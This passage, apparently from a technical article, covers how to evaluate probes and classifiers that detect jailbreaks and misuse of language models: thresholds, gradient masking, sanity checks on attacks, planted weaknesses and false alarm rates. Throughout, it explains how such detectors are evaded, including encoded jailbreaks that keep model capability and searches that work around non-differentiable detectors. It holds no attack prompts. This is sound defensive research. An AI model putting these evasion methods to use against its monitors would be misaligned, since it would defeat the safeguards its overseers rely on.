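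Testing a probe at a different threshold from the one used in production can mislead an evaluator. When Cunningham's group compared detectors on stored jailbreaks, they set each one to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. In production, the probe escalates 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, roughly 55 times that share. Some jailbreaks that pass the probe at the stricter threshold would therefore reach the classifier in production, and it would be wrong to count them as breaches of the system.

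The 5.5% figure covers all traffic, nearly all of which is presumably harmless. It determines the running cost but does not show what share of harmful exchanges the probe escalates, which is the upper limit on the system's recall. If the probe escalates 80% of harmful exchanges, a perfect classifier behind it still leaves 20% unflagged. For an earlier two-stage system without a probe, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal red-teaming data. This keeps the limit high for similar attacks, but a new attack may get more exchanges past the first stage.

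Another error is to multiply two detectors' miss rates to estimate the miss rate of a system that blocks an exchange if either detector fires. If each detector misses 10% of attacks, multiplying gives 1%, but the system's true miss rate can be anywhere from 0% to 10%, depending on how often both detectors miss the same attacks.

Cunningham's group examined this overlap on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human red-teaming. The Haiku-based classifier's ranking of the jailbreaks agreed more with a smaller classifier's ranking than with the probe's. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier also let fewer harmful answers through than using either alone or combining the two classifiers. The group chose the weights for each combination on the same exchanges it used for scoring, which probably made the combinations look better than they are, but equal weights did almost as well for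 the probe and the Haiku-based classifier.

These results are a good reason to combine a probe with a classifier. They are weaker evidence about adaptive attackers, who will look for exchanges that both detectors miss. The later red-teaming campaign is better evidence about such attackers because its participants attacked the complete system.

Testing the complete system can also reveal faults outside the detectors. During development and red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs can act as jailbreaks, and recommend end-to-end tests to check that different implementations behave the same way. Even a probe with perfect recall in a research program offers no protection on requests where the production service fails to run it. The final test should therefore send requests through the same interface customers use, with the same thresholds and code.

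### Pooling over layers and tokens

A single detector can also contain several components. If it reads many layers and tokens, it pools their scores into one result, and the attacker has to beat that result. Suppose five probes read five different layers, and an attack gets past each of them 90% of the time. If one alarm is enough for a flag, these individual rates establish only that the attack evades the detector between 50% and 90% of the time, depending on whether the probes fire on the same attempts. If a flag requires a majority of the probes, they give a range of 83% to 100%.

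Probing more layers does not by itself make a detector hard to evade. *Bypassing Prompt Injection Detectors through Evasive Injections* (Jahed and Alouani, 2026) found that an attacker with full access could usually evade probes on five layers at once. However, the paper's success rates count only evasion, and it includes only a preliminary check of whether the injected instructions still worked.

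Pooling over tokens affects both whether a detector fires and when. Cunningham's team trains the probe with a 16-token average but uses a moving average in production, because the moving average requires storing only one number between tokens. Moderate smoothing reduced the number of harmful answers that got through, but averaging over too many tokens made the probe worse.

Smoothing also delays the alarm. Suppose the moving average starts at a logit of −3, every harmful token has a logit of 3, and each new token gets one eighth of the weight. After k harmful tokens the average is

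3 − 6 × (7/8)ᵏ

which first exceeds 0 at the sixth token. Without smoothing, the probe would have fired at the first. A delay of five tokens rarely matters, but a much longer average could let a substantial part of an answer through. An evaluator who grades only the delivered text will capture this cost.

A test result applies only to the combination of layers, pooling rule and input length tested, because all three are part of the defense. In Cunningham's tests on stored jailbreaks, the probe that read all layers missed about 1.4% of attacks. The team shortened those conversations to at most 20,000 tokens, so the 1.4% does not cover longer ones. Dropping half the layers to save memory, or changing the averaging method, would require testing with a new adaptive attack.

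### Grading the answer by its usefulness

Joint success also depends on how the judge decides whether an answer is usefully harmful. Checking only whether the model complied would count confident nonsense as a success, so Cunningham's group grades the content. For each question, language models use answers from models without safeguards to write a rubric listing the key information in a good answer. An answer passes if it gets at least half the score of a model without safeguards, as in the bounty campaigns.

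A pass mark set at half the unguarded model's score can change between studies. If the unguarded model satisfies 8 of 20 rubric items, an attack needs 4 to pass. If a newer unguarded model that satisfies 18 becomes the baseline, an attack needs 9. An answer that satisfies 6 items would count as a breach in the older study but not in the newer one, although it gives the attacker the same help. Evaluators who compare systems across model generations should either report the raw scores as well or use the same baseline throughout.

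Graders using a rubric also cannot confirm that instructions would work, and testing dangerous instructions is rarely acceptable. Researchers therefore measure usefulness indirectly by applying the same attack to harmless questions with known answers. Cunningham and colleagues did this on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, using two attacks that could evade Anthropic's earlier system of separate input and output classifiers. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other.

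The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The more damaging attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the other removed about half. An attacker using either method would receive many wrong answers, so a judge who counted every compliant answer would overstate the harm.

The attacks are not necessarily 85% or 50% less harmful, because GPQA Diamond tests difficult reasoning, while a harmful request may only require the model to recall a fact. A trained attacker may also spot a wrong answer and ask again. Other attacks may do less damage to the answers. Cunningham and colleagues consider the gap between the two scores worrying because it suggests that attackers could develop methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

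Evidence on newer models supports that concern. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) called this loss of quality the "jailbreak tax". They trained models to refuse harmless questions on subjects such as mathematics, then used eight jailbreaks to get answers they could check. Accuracy fell by as much as 92%. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, but the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length before answering.

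This is partly because many of these jailbreaks encode the question. Weaker models often failed to decode it, while stronger ones succeeded and still answered correctly. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best result, as a patient attacker might.

The loss varied with the task, averaging 21.8% across all models on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on a set of biology questions that relied mostly on recall. Zhu's group treats the link between reasoning and larger losses as suggestive because it used only five sets of questions. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by 40% on average. Lost quality may therefore still hinder attackers on long tasks, even where it hardly affects performance on exam questions.

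The average also hides differences between attacks. Zhu and colleagues report that the strongest known jailbreak against deployed classifiers reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. They advise developers not to rely on degraded answers in a safety case.

Jailbreaks usually make models less accurate, but grading each attempt for usefulness already accounts for any loss of quality. If 20 of 100 attempts produce unflagged answers that pass the rubric, the joint success rate is 20%, and lowering it further would count the same loss twice.

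## Telling a strong detector from a weak attack

Even a correctly calculated joint success rate can be low either because the detector is robust or because the attacker searched badly. If a test produces no unflagged harmful answers, either explanation is possible.

How much that result should change an evaluator's mind depends on the power of the search, meaning the chance that it finds a successful attack if one exists. Call this chance s. Against a truly robust detector, every search fails. Against a vulnerable one, a search fails with probability 1 − s. By Bayes' rule, a failed search therefore multiplies the odds that the detector is robust by

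1 / (1 − s)

Suppose an evaluator starts with a 10% belief that a detector is robust. The table shows what they should believe after one failed search.

| Power of the search | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the detector is robust |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 11% |
| 50% | 2 | 18% |
| 95% | 20 | 69% |

A failed attack is little evidence that a detector is strong if the search behind it was weak, however long it ran. A developer who reports a failed attack should therefore also give evidence of how strong the attack was.

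*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) compares a robustness claim to a theorem and the evaluation to its proof. A mathematician who finds an error in a proof doesn't have to show that the theorem is false. Likewise, a critic who shows that the attack was too weak has removed the support for the robustness claim, even if nobody has broken the defense yet.

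### Gradient masking

Many automated attacks are weak because they rely on gradients that the defense has made useless. This problem, called gradient masking, makes successful attacks harder to find but doesn't eliminate them. Athalye and colleagues found three causes of it in the image defenses they broke, and each could also occur in a misuse detector.

One cause of a weak attack is a step in the detector's calculation that isn't differentiable. MTK has such a step because it ranks reference prompts by their distance from the attacker's prompt. Suppose the closest malicious reference is at a distance of 1.8 and the closest benign one is at 2.0, so the benign reference ranks second. If the attacker reduces the benign distance to 1.9 and the malicious distance stays the same, the benign reference still ranks second. The detector's output hasn't changed, so the gradient is zero, even though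 the attacker is halfway to changing the ranking.

Gradients can also vanish numerically. The gradient of a linear probe's score is s(1 − s)w, where s here is the score. At a logit of 20, the score is about two billionths below 1, so 32-bit floating point rounds it to exactly 1 and the computed gradient is zero. The probe then looks impossible to influence, even though its logit still changes with the activations.

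Randomness is the third cause. If a detector adds noise to the activations, its gradient differs from run to run, and any one run's gradient may point in the wrong direction. Athalye's group examined an image defense that randomly switched off parts of the network. Its developers had tested it only with a single-step attack. An attack that accounted for the randomness reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%.

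The MTK paper presents being "hard to directly optimize against" as a strength of its detector. This property makes the detector harder to test, but it is weak evidence of security, because attackers can approximate the missing gradient or search without one. It also adds little protection in a hosted service, where customers already can't compute gradients.

### Checks that a working attack should pass

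Carlini and colleagues recommend several sanity checks, most of which rely on the fact that an attacker with more options can still use the old ones. If the measured success rate falls when the attacker gets more options, the search must have missed attacks that work.

An unrestricted attack on an image classifier should always succeed, because the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Even some limited attacks should reduce the classifier to guessing. For example, an attacker who can change every pixel by half of its range can turn any image into the same uniform grey. An evaluator who reports high accuracy under such an attack has made a mistake.

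An attack that improves its input over many steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single step, and its success rate should not fall when it is allowed to change the input more. Carlini's group also suggests doubling the number of steps. If the attack then succeeds much more often, the original search stopped too early, and its failures are weak evidence that the defense works.

Similarly, access to gradients should not make an attacker do worse, because the attacker can ignore them. Athalye's group applied this reasoning to thermometer encoding, a defense that changes how an image classifier represents colours. Its developers reported 80% accuracy under a direct attack with full access, but only 67% under attacks transferred from another model, which should have been weaker. Athalye and colleagues took the reversal as a sign of gradient masking, and their own attack reduced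 the accuracy to 30%.

Random guessing is also a useful comparison because it doesn't depend on gradients. If random changes get past the detector where a sophisticated search fails, the evaluator needs a better search.

Small reversals can be due to chance. If an attack succeeds on 40 of 100 requests and a version with more budget succeeds on 36 of another 100, the difference is well within sampling error, but a drop from 40 to 15 would not be. Running both versions on the same requests makes real reversals easier to see.

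An attack can pass all these checks and still be too weak. Carlini and colleagues warn that a defense could satisfy every recommendation on their list and still be completely ineffective, and that some of the strongest known defenses don't satisfy all of them.

### The same checks for a probe

An attack on a misuse detector must get a harmful answer and avoid being flagged. To test the attack's strength, an evaluator can drop one of these goals and check that the other becomes easy to reach. With image classifiers, an evaluator can test an attack by allowing larger changes to the image, but jailbreakers may already write anything they like, so that test doesn't work for them.

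The attack should get harmful answers when the detector is off. If it gets them for only 3% of requests, a joint success rate of 3% or less with the detector on is almost no evidence of how strong the detector is. The static attack that Nasr's group ran on GPT-5 Mini fails this check because it never succeeded, even without a defense.

An attack should evade the detector when the model's answer no longer has to be harmful. A detector with a 1% false positive rate lets through 99% of benign requests, so a search that is allowed to rewrite a harmful request in any way should be able to find an unflagged input. If it can't, the search probably isn't responding to the detector at all.

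The attack must also still be in effect in the setup that the evaluator scores. A length limit might cut off part of the attack text, or the service might insert its own instructions and change the activations. The evaluator might also develop the attack against one version of the probe and score it on another. The evaluator can check for these problems by sending each finished attack through the complete system and confirming that the model receives the full text and that the detector's score matches the one recorded during the search.

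Sometimes an attack can get harmful answers and can evade the detector, but rarely does both at once. Suppose it gets harmful answers to 80% of requests with the detector off, and evades the detector on 90% when the answer doesn't matter, but does both on only 2%. The detector may be reading something the model needs in order to give a harmful answer, which is what a developer hopes for. Or the search may be bad at pursuing two goals together, for example because each gain on one brings an equal loss on the other until time runs out.

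The 80% and 90% come from separate runs, so they can't be combined into limits on joint success as in the MTK table. Instead, the evaluator can gradually shift the search's emphasis from one goal to the other and record both rates at each setting. If several kinds of search produce less useful answers as evasion improves, a real conflict between the goals becomes more plausible. If the rates change erratically from one setting to the next, the search is unreliable. The evaluator can also restart the search from inputs that already achieve one goal, or ask people to try to achieve both.

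### Planting a weakness

A more direct test is a positive control, in which the evaluator runs the attack where they know it can succeed. Medical laboratories do this when they include in each batch of virus tests a sample known to contain the virus. If that sample comes back negative, the laboratory can't trust the other negative results in the batch.

Zimmermann and colleagues built one for image defenses. For each image, they make a version of the defended classifier with a guaranteed weakness:

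1. Keep every layer of the classifier except the last.
2. Generate random altered versions of the image. Some lie well within the permitted distance of the original and others exactly at the limit.
3. Train a new last layer to label the closer versions 0 and those at the limit 1. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Run the developers' original attack on the new classifier, starting from the unaltered image.

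Every version at the limit is now a permitted change that switches the label, so there is always one for the attack to find. The attack's test score is the share of images on which it finds such a change, and Zimmermann's group requires at least 0.95. The group also tries random changes, using about as many guesses as the attack has queries. If guessing does nearly as well as the attack, the planted weakness is too easy to find, and a high score is only weak evidence that the attack is strong.

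Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defenses, a different selection from the thirteen that Tramèr's group broke. For eleven of them, the original attacks failed the test. In one case, the attack found the planted weakness only 4% of the time. The researchers then discovered that part of the classifier had kept changing while the attack ran, although the attack was supposed to test a fixed classifier. After they corrected this and ran a longer search, the attack found every planted weakness, and the defense's accuracy under attack fell from 60% to at most 1%.

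The two attacks that passed were also flawed. For one defense, random guesses succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. For the other, the developers had set a working attack to change whatever label the classifier predicted, instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test couldn't reveal this error because the planted classifier makes no mistakes on the original images.

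Stronger attacks that broke four of the defenses still scored below 0.95. A successful attack therefore counts even if its score is low, but when a low-scoring attack fails, the failure doesn't show whether the defense is strong.

When there is a detector, the test needs two versions. In the regular version, the evaluator plants only changes that the detector doesn't flag. This version may be too easy, because a detector built for the original task might rarely flag anything in the new one, so an attack that ignores the detector could pass. In the inverted version, the evaluator plants only changes that the detector does flag, and the attack must find one. An attack that properly accounts for the detector should pass both versions.

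For one of the three detectors in the study, the developers' attack targeted only the classifier. That attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. Zimmermann's group replaced it with an attack on both the classifier and the detector, and the new attack scored 0.99. The defense's accuracy under attack fell from the reported 99% to below 12%.

An evaluator could adapt this idea to a misuse probe by training a copy with a few known jailbreaks labelled as benign. After confirming that these jailbreaks now get harmful answers without a flag, the evaluator would run the attack without revealing which jailbreaks were relabelled. If the attack finds unflagged harmful answers for 19 of 20 requests, its estimated power is 95% for weaknesses of this kind. An attack that ignores the probe should do much worse. If it doesn't, the new labels have damaged the probe so badly that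 almost anything gets through.

The estimate would probably be too optimistic, because a planted weakness may be easier to find than a natural one, but it would still expose a search that can't find anything.

### Signs that a search went wrong

A positive control can show that an attack is weak without showing why. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) look for the cause by monitoring the attack's search. They argue that written advice has not been enough, since researchers published thirteen wrongly evaluated defenses after Carlini's group published its recommendations.

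"Indicators of Attack Failure" identifies six ways a gradient-based search can fail and gives an automatic warning sign for each. The last column of the table gives possible equivalents for a misuse detector.

| Failure | Warning sign | Possible case with a detector |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or the program can't compute it | The detector returns only a verdict or a rank |
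| Unstable gradient | Tiny changes to the input cause large swings in the measure of progress | The detector adds noise to the activations |
| Discarded success | An earlier attempt succeeded, but the program returns a later one that failed | The evaluator saves only the final prompt |
| Search too short | The search was still making progress when it ended | The evaluator set a low limit on attempts |
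| Wrong target | The attack beats a stand-in for the defense but not the defense itself | A substitute probe differs too much from the real one |
| Dead end | The attack fails even without restrictions | The search gets stuck on prompts that the model refuses |

Pintor's group found that the four most widely used Python libraries for attacking image classifiers made the mistake of discarding successes. Anyone who ran a standard attack from one of them could have overstated a defense's strength.

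The wrong-target failure matters most for detectors. When part of a defense is awkward to include in the search, an evaluator may leave it out, attack the rest and hope the attack also works on the complete system. If the attack beats the simplified version but not the real one, the indicator flags a failed transfer, and the evaluator knows that the search succeeded against the wrong target.

Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which finds known kinds of bugs but can't prove that none remain. A stronger attack may still exist even if no warning appears. The gradient indicators don't apply to people or to programs that rewrite prompts without gradients, but those attackers can still lose track of a prompt that worked, stop too soon or practise on the wrong target.

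### Scoring each request by its best attack

Once several attacks have passed these checks, the evaluator has to combine their results. Athalye's group recommends scoring each request by the attack that does best on it, which gives the rate P from the discussion of threat models.

Comparing results request by request can also expose a weak search that average success rates hide. Suppose a full-access attack succeeds on 40 of 100 requests and a text-only attack succeeds on 12, including 9 where the full-access attack failed. The full-access search then missed at least 9 attacks that were available to it, even though its average was higher. Counting a success by either attack raises the combined score to 49%, and the evaluator can investigate the 9 failures.

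Using the best attack for each input also settles comparisons between defenses when one resists attack X better and the other resists attack Y better, because each defense gets a single score under the same threat model. Carlini and colleagues consider separate results for X and Y unhelpful in such cases, especially if one of the attacks is weak.

However, scoring each request by its best attack also makes the judge's mistakes more likely to count as successes. Suppose 20 attacks all fail on every request, and the judge independently mistakes 2% of the harmless answers for harmful ones. Then 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, of the requests will appear to have a successful attack. The evaluator should recheck every apparent success before counting it. The reported budget must also cover all 20 attacks, since a real attacker would have to run them all too.

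### Circuit Breakers under later attacks

Circuit Breakers, a 2024 defense that trains a model's internal representations, shows how much results can depend on the attack. Its developers reported low attack success, but a later test measured 95%, and Nasr's group reported 100% on HarmBench. Because the defense has no separate detector, the attack success rate alone measures whether the attacker beat the whole defense.

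The low and high figures can both be correct, because each describes a particular set of attacks. They should not be averaged, because each test sets only an upper limit on robustness. The later tests lowered that limit to 5% and then to zero, at least for the questions and models they used.

Part of the increase could come from a more lenient judge, different questions or more attempts per question, rather than from better attacks. But these factors would need to have very large effects for the original conclusion to hold. Even if one in four of the successes the judges counted were actually failures, the true rates would be 71% and 75%.

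### What the attacks on MTK can support

Nobody has published a comparable re-evaluation of MTK, so the evidence comes from the developers' own tests. Zhang and colleagues could not optimize an attack directly against the detector because its ranks give no usable gradient. Instead, they used stand-in objectives, smoother quantities that an attack can minimize and that should fall as the prompt becomes harder to detect. They tried three of these objectives on Llama-2, each at nine levels of emphasis on evasion, for 27 settings in total.

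The recall of 0.76 in the earlier comparison of detectors comes from one of these settings. Zhang's group took the objective it considered closest to MTK's calculation and chose the level of emphasis with the highest attack success rate. Choosing by success rate can favour the detector, because an attack that produces fewer harmful answers may get more of them past the detector. The full results show how much the choice mattered.

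| Setting on Llama-2 | Attack success | Recall | Joint success as calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published comparison | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Highest attack success and joint success | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Fewer harmful answers, more evasion | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Lowest recall | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

Selecting by joint success would have raised the headline figure only from 0.17 to 0.19. The larger problem is that the attacks may have been weak.

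With one of the objectives, recall rose from 0.75 to 1.00 as the search put more emphasis on evasion, and attack success fell to almost zero. More emphasis on evasion should have lowered recall, so this objective was a poor guide for the search. With the objective that the group considered closest to MTK, recall moved between 0.71 and 0.95 without a clear trend, and was 0.76 at both the lowest and the highest emphasis. Only the remaining objective ended with much lower recall, at 0.29, and its recall had reached 1.00 at an intermediate emphasis.

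The setting with a recall of 0.29 got most of its prompts past MTK, although few of them produced harmful answers. This shows that an attack of this type can hide a harmful request from the detector even though the original request remains in the prompt. If the other two objectives used similar requests, their recall stayed at 0.71 or higher at least partly because the search failed to find prompts that evade MTK. All three attacks were also variations on a single gradient-based method, so they may share its weaknesses.

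An attacker could also try all 27 settings on each request. The combined success rate would be only 0.19 if the settings all succeeded on the same requests, but it could in principle reach 1 if they succeeded on different ones, because the 27 calculated joint success rates add up to 2.10. Publishing the results for each request would show where in this range the combined rate falls.

The number of attacks behind each figure is also uncertain. Zhang's group describes tests with 500 attacks, but all nine recall values for the objective in the published comparison match multiples of 1/21 after rounding. That would be a strange coincidence with 500 attacks, so the recall figures may be based on about 21. The attack success rates don't follow the same pattern, so this explanation is uncertain. If MTK flagged 16 of 21 attacks, the 95% interval for its recall is 53% to 92%. With the same recall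 on 500 attacks, it would be about 72% to 80%.

MTK's recall was 0.85 on Vicuna and averaged 0.85 over the 27 settings on Llama-2. The Llama-2 average includes six settings in which no attack got a harmful answer and MTK flagged every attempt. Without them, it falls to 0.81. The group didn't publish results for a full set of settings on Vicuna, so readers can't check whether recall dropped sharply at some settings there too.

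MTK's recall of 0.76 to 0.85 therefore supports the claim that it caught most of the attacks in the chosen settings, many more than the older detectors did. It doesn't establish a minimum recall against full-access attackers, since MTK's recall was 0.29 in another setting. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that future work may find stronger attacks.

A positive control could test whether the searches were good enough. Zimmermann's group notes that its test needs changes for nearest-neighbour classifiers, and MTK also relies on neighbours. One option would be to add close variants of a known jailbreak to MTK's benign reference prompts until that jailbreak passes unflagged. If the three searches still found nothing, their earlier failures would be little evidence that MTK is strong.

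### People and automated searches

Human attackers can also reveal attacks that an automated search misses. In the comparison by Nasr's group, people collectively succeeded in all 29 scenarios, while the search failed in nine. An evaluator who relied on the search alone would have counted those nine as secure.

The comparison puts s, the power of the search, at roughly 69%, but with only 29 scenarios the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. One failed search with a power of 69% would raise the evaluator's belief that a detector is robust from 10% to 26%. The scenarios involved prompt injection rather than probes, so the same search might be more or less powerful against a misuse detector.

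Automated searches are cheaper to repeat than human tests, which matters when a developer retrains a probe every few weeks. People are better at working out why an attack failed and changing the approach, as Carlini and Wagner did when they redesigned their attack on the randomised image detector.

It makes sense to run the automated search first and then give people the requests on which it failed. If they succeed on many of these, the search was weak, and the evaluator shouldn't rely on it alone after the next retraining. If experienced attackers who fully understand the detector and have enough time also fail, the case for the detector is stronger. The evaluator should also give them some requests with a planted weakness, because people can miss things too.

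## Measuring false alarms on benign use

An attacker's success rate may be low only because the detector flags most messages, harmful or not. A detector that flags every message is impossible to evade, but it makes the service unusable. One of the probes built by Kramár and colleagues came close to this extreme. It caught every attack placed inside a very long prompt, but it also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. A recall or joint success rate therefore means little without the same detector's false positive rate.

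### One threshold for both measurements

Recall and the false positive rate describe the same detector only if the evaluator measures both at the same threshold. Otherwise a developer could report the recall from a low threshold and the false positive rate from a high one. Kramár's group published results for one probe design under two rules for choosing the threshold. The main rule weights missed attacks five times as heavily as the alternative.

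| Measurement | Main rule | Alternative rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 7% | 2% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2% | 8% |
| Automatically rewritten attacks missed | 42% | 70% |

The team did not test any single probe that flags 0.2% of coding prompts and misses 2% of known jailbreaks. Those are the best figures from separate columns. The columns may also come from different trained copies of a design, because the team trained each design 100 times and used the same rule to choose among the copies.

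The evaluator should set the threshold before the attack begins, using benign exchanges that appear in neither the training data nor the final test. A probe tends to give lower scores to the benign examples it trained on than to new ones, so a threshold chosen on training data will produce too many false alarms in use. A threshold chosen on the test data is certain to meet the target false alarm rate on that data, so the evaluator can't tell from the test whether the rate will hold on new traffic.

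Choosing the threshold after the attack can make a detector look more robust than it is. Suppose an attacker knows that the threshold is 0.8 and writes requests that score 0.78. If the evaluator then lowers the threshold to 0.75, the detector catches all of them, but an attacker who knew the new threshold would have aimed for a lower score.

If the false positive rate in the final test differs from the intended rate, the evaluator should report the measured rate and leave the threshold unchanged. A developer who finds that rate unacceptable can move the threshold, but this changes the defense, which then needs a new adaptive attack. Kramár and colleagues changed their rule once because the first version led to very high rates of missed attacks. They disclosed the change and published both sets of results, so readers can judge how much it mattered.

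### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

Bailey and colleagues reported recall at a false positive rate of 1%. To measure this with 1,000 benign exchanges, an evaluator sorts their scores and sets the threshold at the eleventh highest, so that ten exchanges score above it. Recall is the share of attacks that score above that threshold. Fixing the false positive rate makes it possible to compare detectors with different scoring scales, and it rules out a detector that flags everything.

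Recall can depend heavily on the chosen false positive rate. Zhang and colleagues measured it for three activation detectors at five rates, using a standard automated attack that did not target the detectors.

| Detector | 0.1% | 1% | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSF | 12% | 19% | 30% | 31% | 43% |
| HiddenDetect | 3% | 52% | 74% | 83% | 88% |
| MTK | 19% | 74% | 90% | 93% | 95% |

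HiddenDetect caught far more attacks than HSF at a false positive rate of 5%, but fewer at 0.1%. MTK's recall fell from 93% to 19% between the same two rates. Even a small error in the threshold can change the measured recall. An evaluator who aimed for a 1% false positive rate with HiddenDetect but flagged 2.5% of benign prompts would report a recall of 74% instead of 52%.

The figures at a 0.1% false alarm rate are also the least reliable. Zhang's team generally tested with 500 benign prompts, and 0.1% of 500 is half a prompt, so the threshold depends almost entirely on the one or two prompts that happen to score highest.

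Recall at a 1% false alarm rate is convenient for comparing research results, but that rate may be too high for any deployment. A company that can accept false alarms on only 0.05% of benign exchanges needs to know the recall at that rate, which could be much lower.

### From rates to numbers of alarms

Harmful requests are rare, so even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones. Let π be the share of exchanges that are harmful, R the recall and F the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are correct, called precision, is

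πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. The table also shows the results if the false positive rate is 0.05%, and if an adaptive attack lowers the recall to 20%.

| False positive rate | Recall | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
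|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 90% | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| 1% | 20% | 20 | 9,999 | 0.2% |
| 0.05% | 20% | 20 | 500 | 3.8% |

If each alarm takes five minutes to review, the detector in the first row creates about 840 hours of work and the one in the second row about 49. Under the adaptive attack, reviewers do almost as much work as before but find only 20 of the 100 harmful exchanges.

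The company might not notice the attack from its alarm counts. At a false positive rate of 1%, the total number of alarms falls by 70, from 10,089 to 10,019. Chance alone would typically change the number of false alarms by about 100 from one set of a million exchanges to the next, so a stable flag rate is no evidence that attackers have failed to get past the detector.

The developer also cannot simply lower the threshold until recall returns to 90%, because doing so could cause too many false alarms. If the false positive rate rose to 10%, the service would have about 100,000 false alarms per million exchanges. An evaluator who tests a retrained or recalibrated detector should therefore remeasure false alarms as well as recall.

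### Flags, escalations and refusals

A company rarely knows which of its real exchanges are benign, so it can't measure the false positive rate on them directly. It can measure the flag rate, which is the share of all traffic that the detector flags:

flag rate = πR + (1 − π)F

In the second row of the table above, the detector flags 590 of a million exchanges, a flag rate of 0.059%. This is slightly higher than the false positive rate of 0.05% because it includes the 90 true alarms. When harmful requests are rare, the flag rate is in effect an upper limit on the false positive rate, which could be much lower if most flags are correct.

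A refusal rate measures how often users don't get an answer. It can be lower than the detector's flag rate if some flags only trigger another check, or higher if it includes requests that the model refused by itself. An evaluator can run the same benign requests with the detector on and off, and count those that get an answer only when it is off.

Companies also use these terms differently. Cunningham and colleagues define their flag rate as the proportion of queries refused, so their 0.05% figure for production traffic is the refusal rate of the whole safeguard system. The probe escalated about 5.5% of that traffic, so about one in 110 escalated exchanges ended in a refusal.

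The first stage can raise so many flags because a false alarm there usually leads only to a second check. If the service had refused everything the probe flagged, it would have refused about 55,000 of every million exchanges instead of 500. A high false positive rate can therefore be acceptable for a probe that only escalates, as long as the evaluator also reports the rate for the whole system.

Cunningham's group measured these rates in a shadow deployment, where the system scored real traffic without changing what users saw. This gives a developer a realistic flag rate before false alarms affect any customers.

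The harm from a false alarm also depends on whether flags accumulate. A customer who sends 1,000 benign requests a month, each with an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, has a 39% chance of at least one flag. If the service closed accounts after a single flag, it would lose a large share of its heaviest users. A test of a detector used for bans therefore needs to measure the false positive rate per account as well as per exchange. In practice, false alarms tend to fall repeatedly on the same people, because someone whose work resembles an attack will probably keep sending similar requests.

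### How the benign data change the result

A detector's false positive rate depends on the benign exchanges used to measure it. Cunningham and colleagues set several systems to each refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public dataset. On real traffic, the older pair of separate input and output classifiers refused 0.073%, almost twice the 0.038% refused by the single classifier that read the whole exchange.

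Even an average over real traffic can hide a group of users who get many false alarms. With thresholds set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, Cunningham's group found that the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, although they gave no figure. A chemist could therefore get false alarms much more often than the overall rate suggests.

Suppose that 1% of benign traffic comes from security researchers, and that a detector flags 7% of their requests but only 0.05% of everyone else's. The overall false positive rate is about 0.12%, which looks low, but nearly 60% of all false alarms fall on the researchers, whose work the company may particularly want to support. An evaluator should therefore report the overall rate on ordinary traffic and a separate rate on hard negatives, which are benign inputs that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about baking a bomb-shaped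 cake.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight detectors in this way. They set each threshold to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, then replaced the ordinary prompts in the test with 500 hard negatives from the public OR-Bench collection. HSF flagged 32% of them. SelfDefend, which uses GPT-3.5 to classify prompts and doesn't use activations, flagged 55%. SelfDefend also caught 99% of the jailbreaks and flagged only 4% of ordinary prompts, so it would have looked excellent without the test on hard negatives.

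Not every detector did much worse on hard negatives. HiddenDetect's false alarm rate rose only from 5% to 6%, and SaP's fell from 4% to 3%. Training on hard negatives reduced false alarms for some detectors but often lowered recall too. SaP's false alarm rate fell to 1%, but its recall dropped from 73% to 41%. SelfDefend's false alarm rate fell from 55% to 26% with no loss of recall.

MTK had the lowest rate before this extra training, at 2%, but it had already received similar examples. Of its 800 benign reference prompts, 200 were hard negatives from OR-Bench, which also supplied the test prompts. Zhang's group write that the reference and evaluation data came from different datasets, but that can't be entirely right for the hard negatives. They also don't describe any rule that prevented the same prompt from appearing in both sets.

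The 2% may not hold for hard negatives from elsewhere, because prompts from one collection are likely to share topics and wording. A test on a different collection would show whether it does. Exact duplicates are probably a smaller problem. If the team had drawn 200 reference prompts and 500 test prompts at random from all 80,000 in the collection, the expected overlap would be 200 × 500 / 80,000 = 1.25 prompts. The team sampled from a smaller pool, but the overlap would still be small unless the pool was tiny.

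Zhang and colleagues excluded hard negatives that the model refused, reasoning that a detector relying on the model's internal signals couldn't be expected to call them benign. This is reasonable for measuring how many requests the detector blocks beyond those the model already refuses. But it probably removes some of the hardest cases, and a developer who later trained the model to refuse fewer harmless questions would still need to know whether the detector flags those questions.

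### How many benign exchanges a test needs

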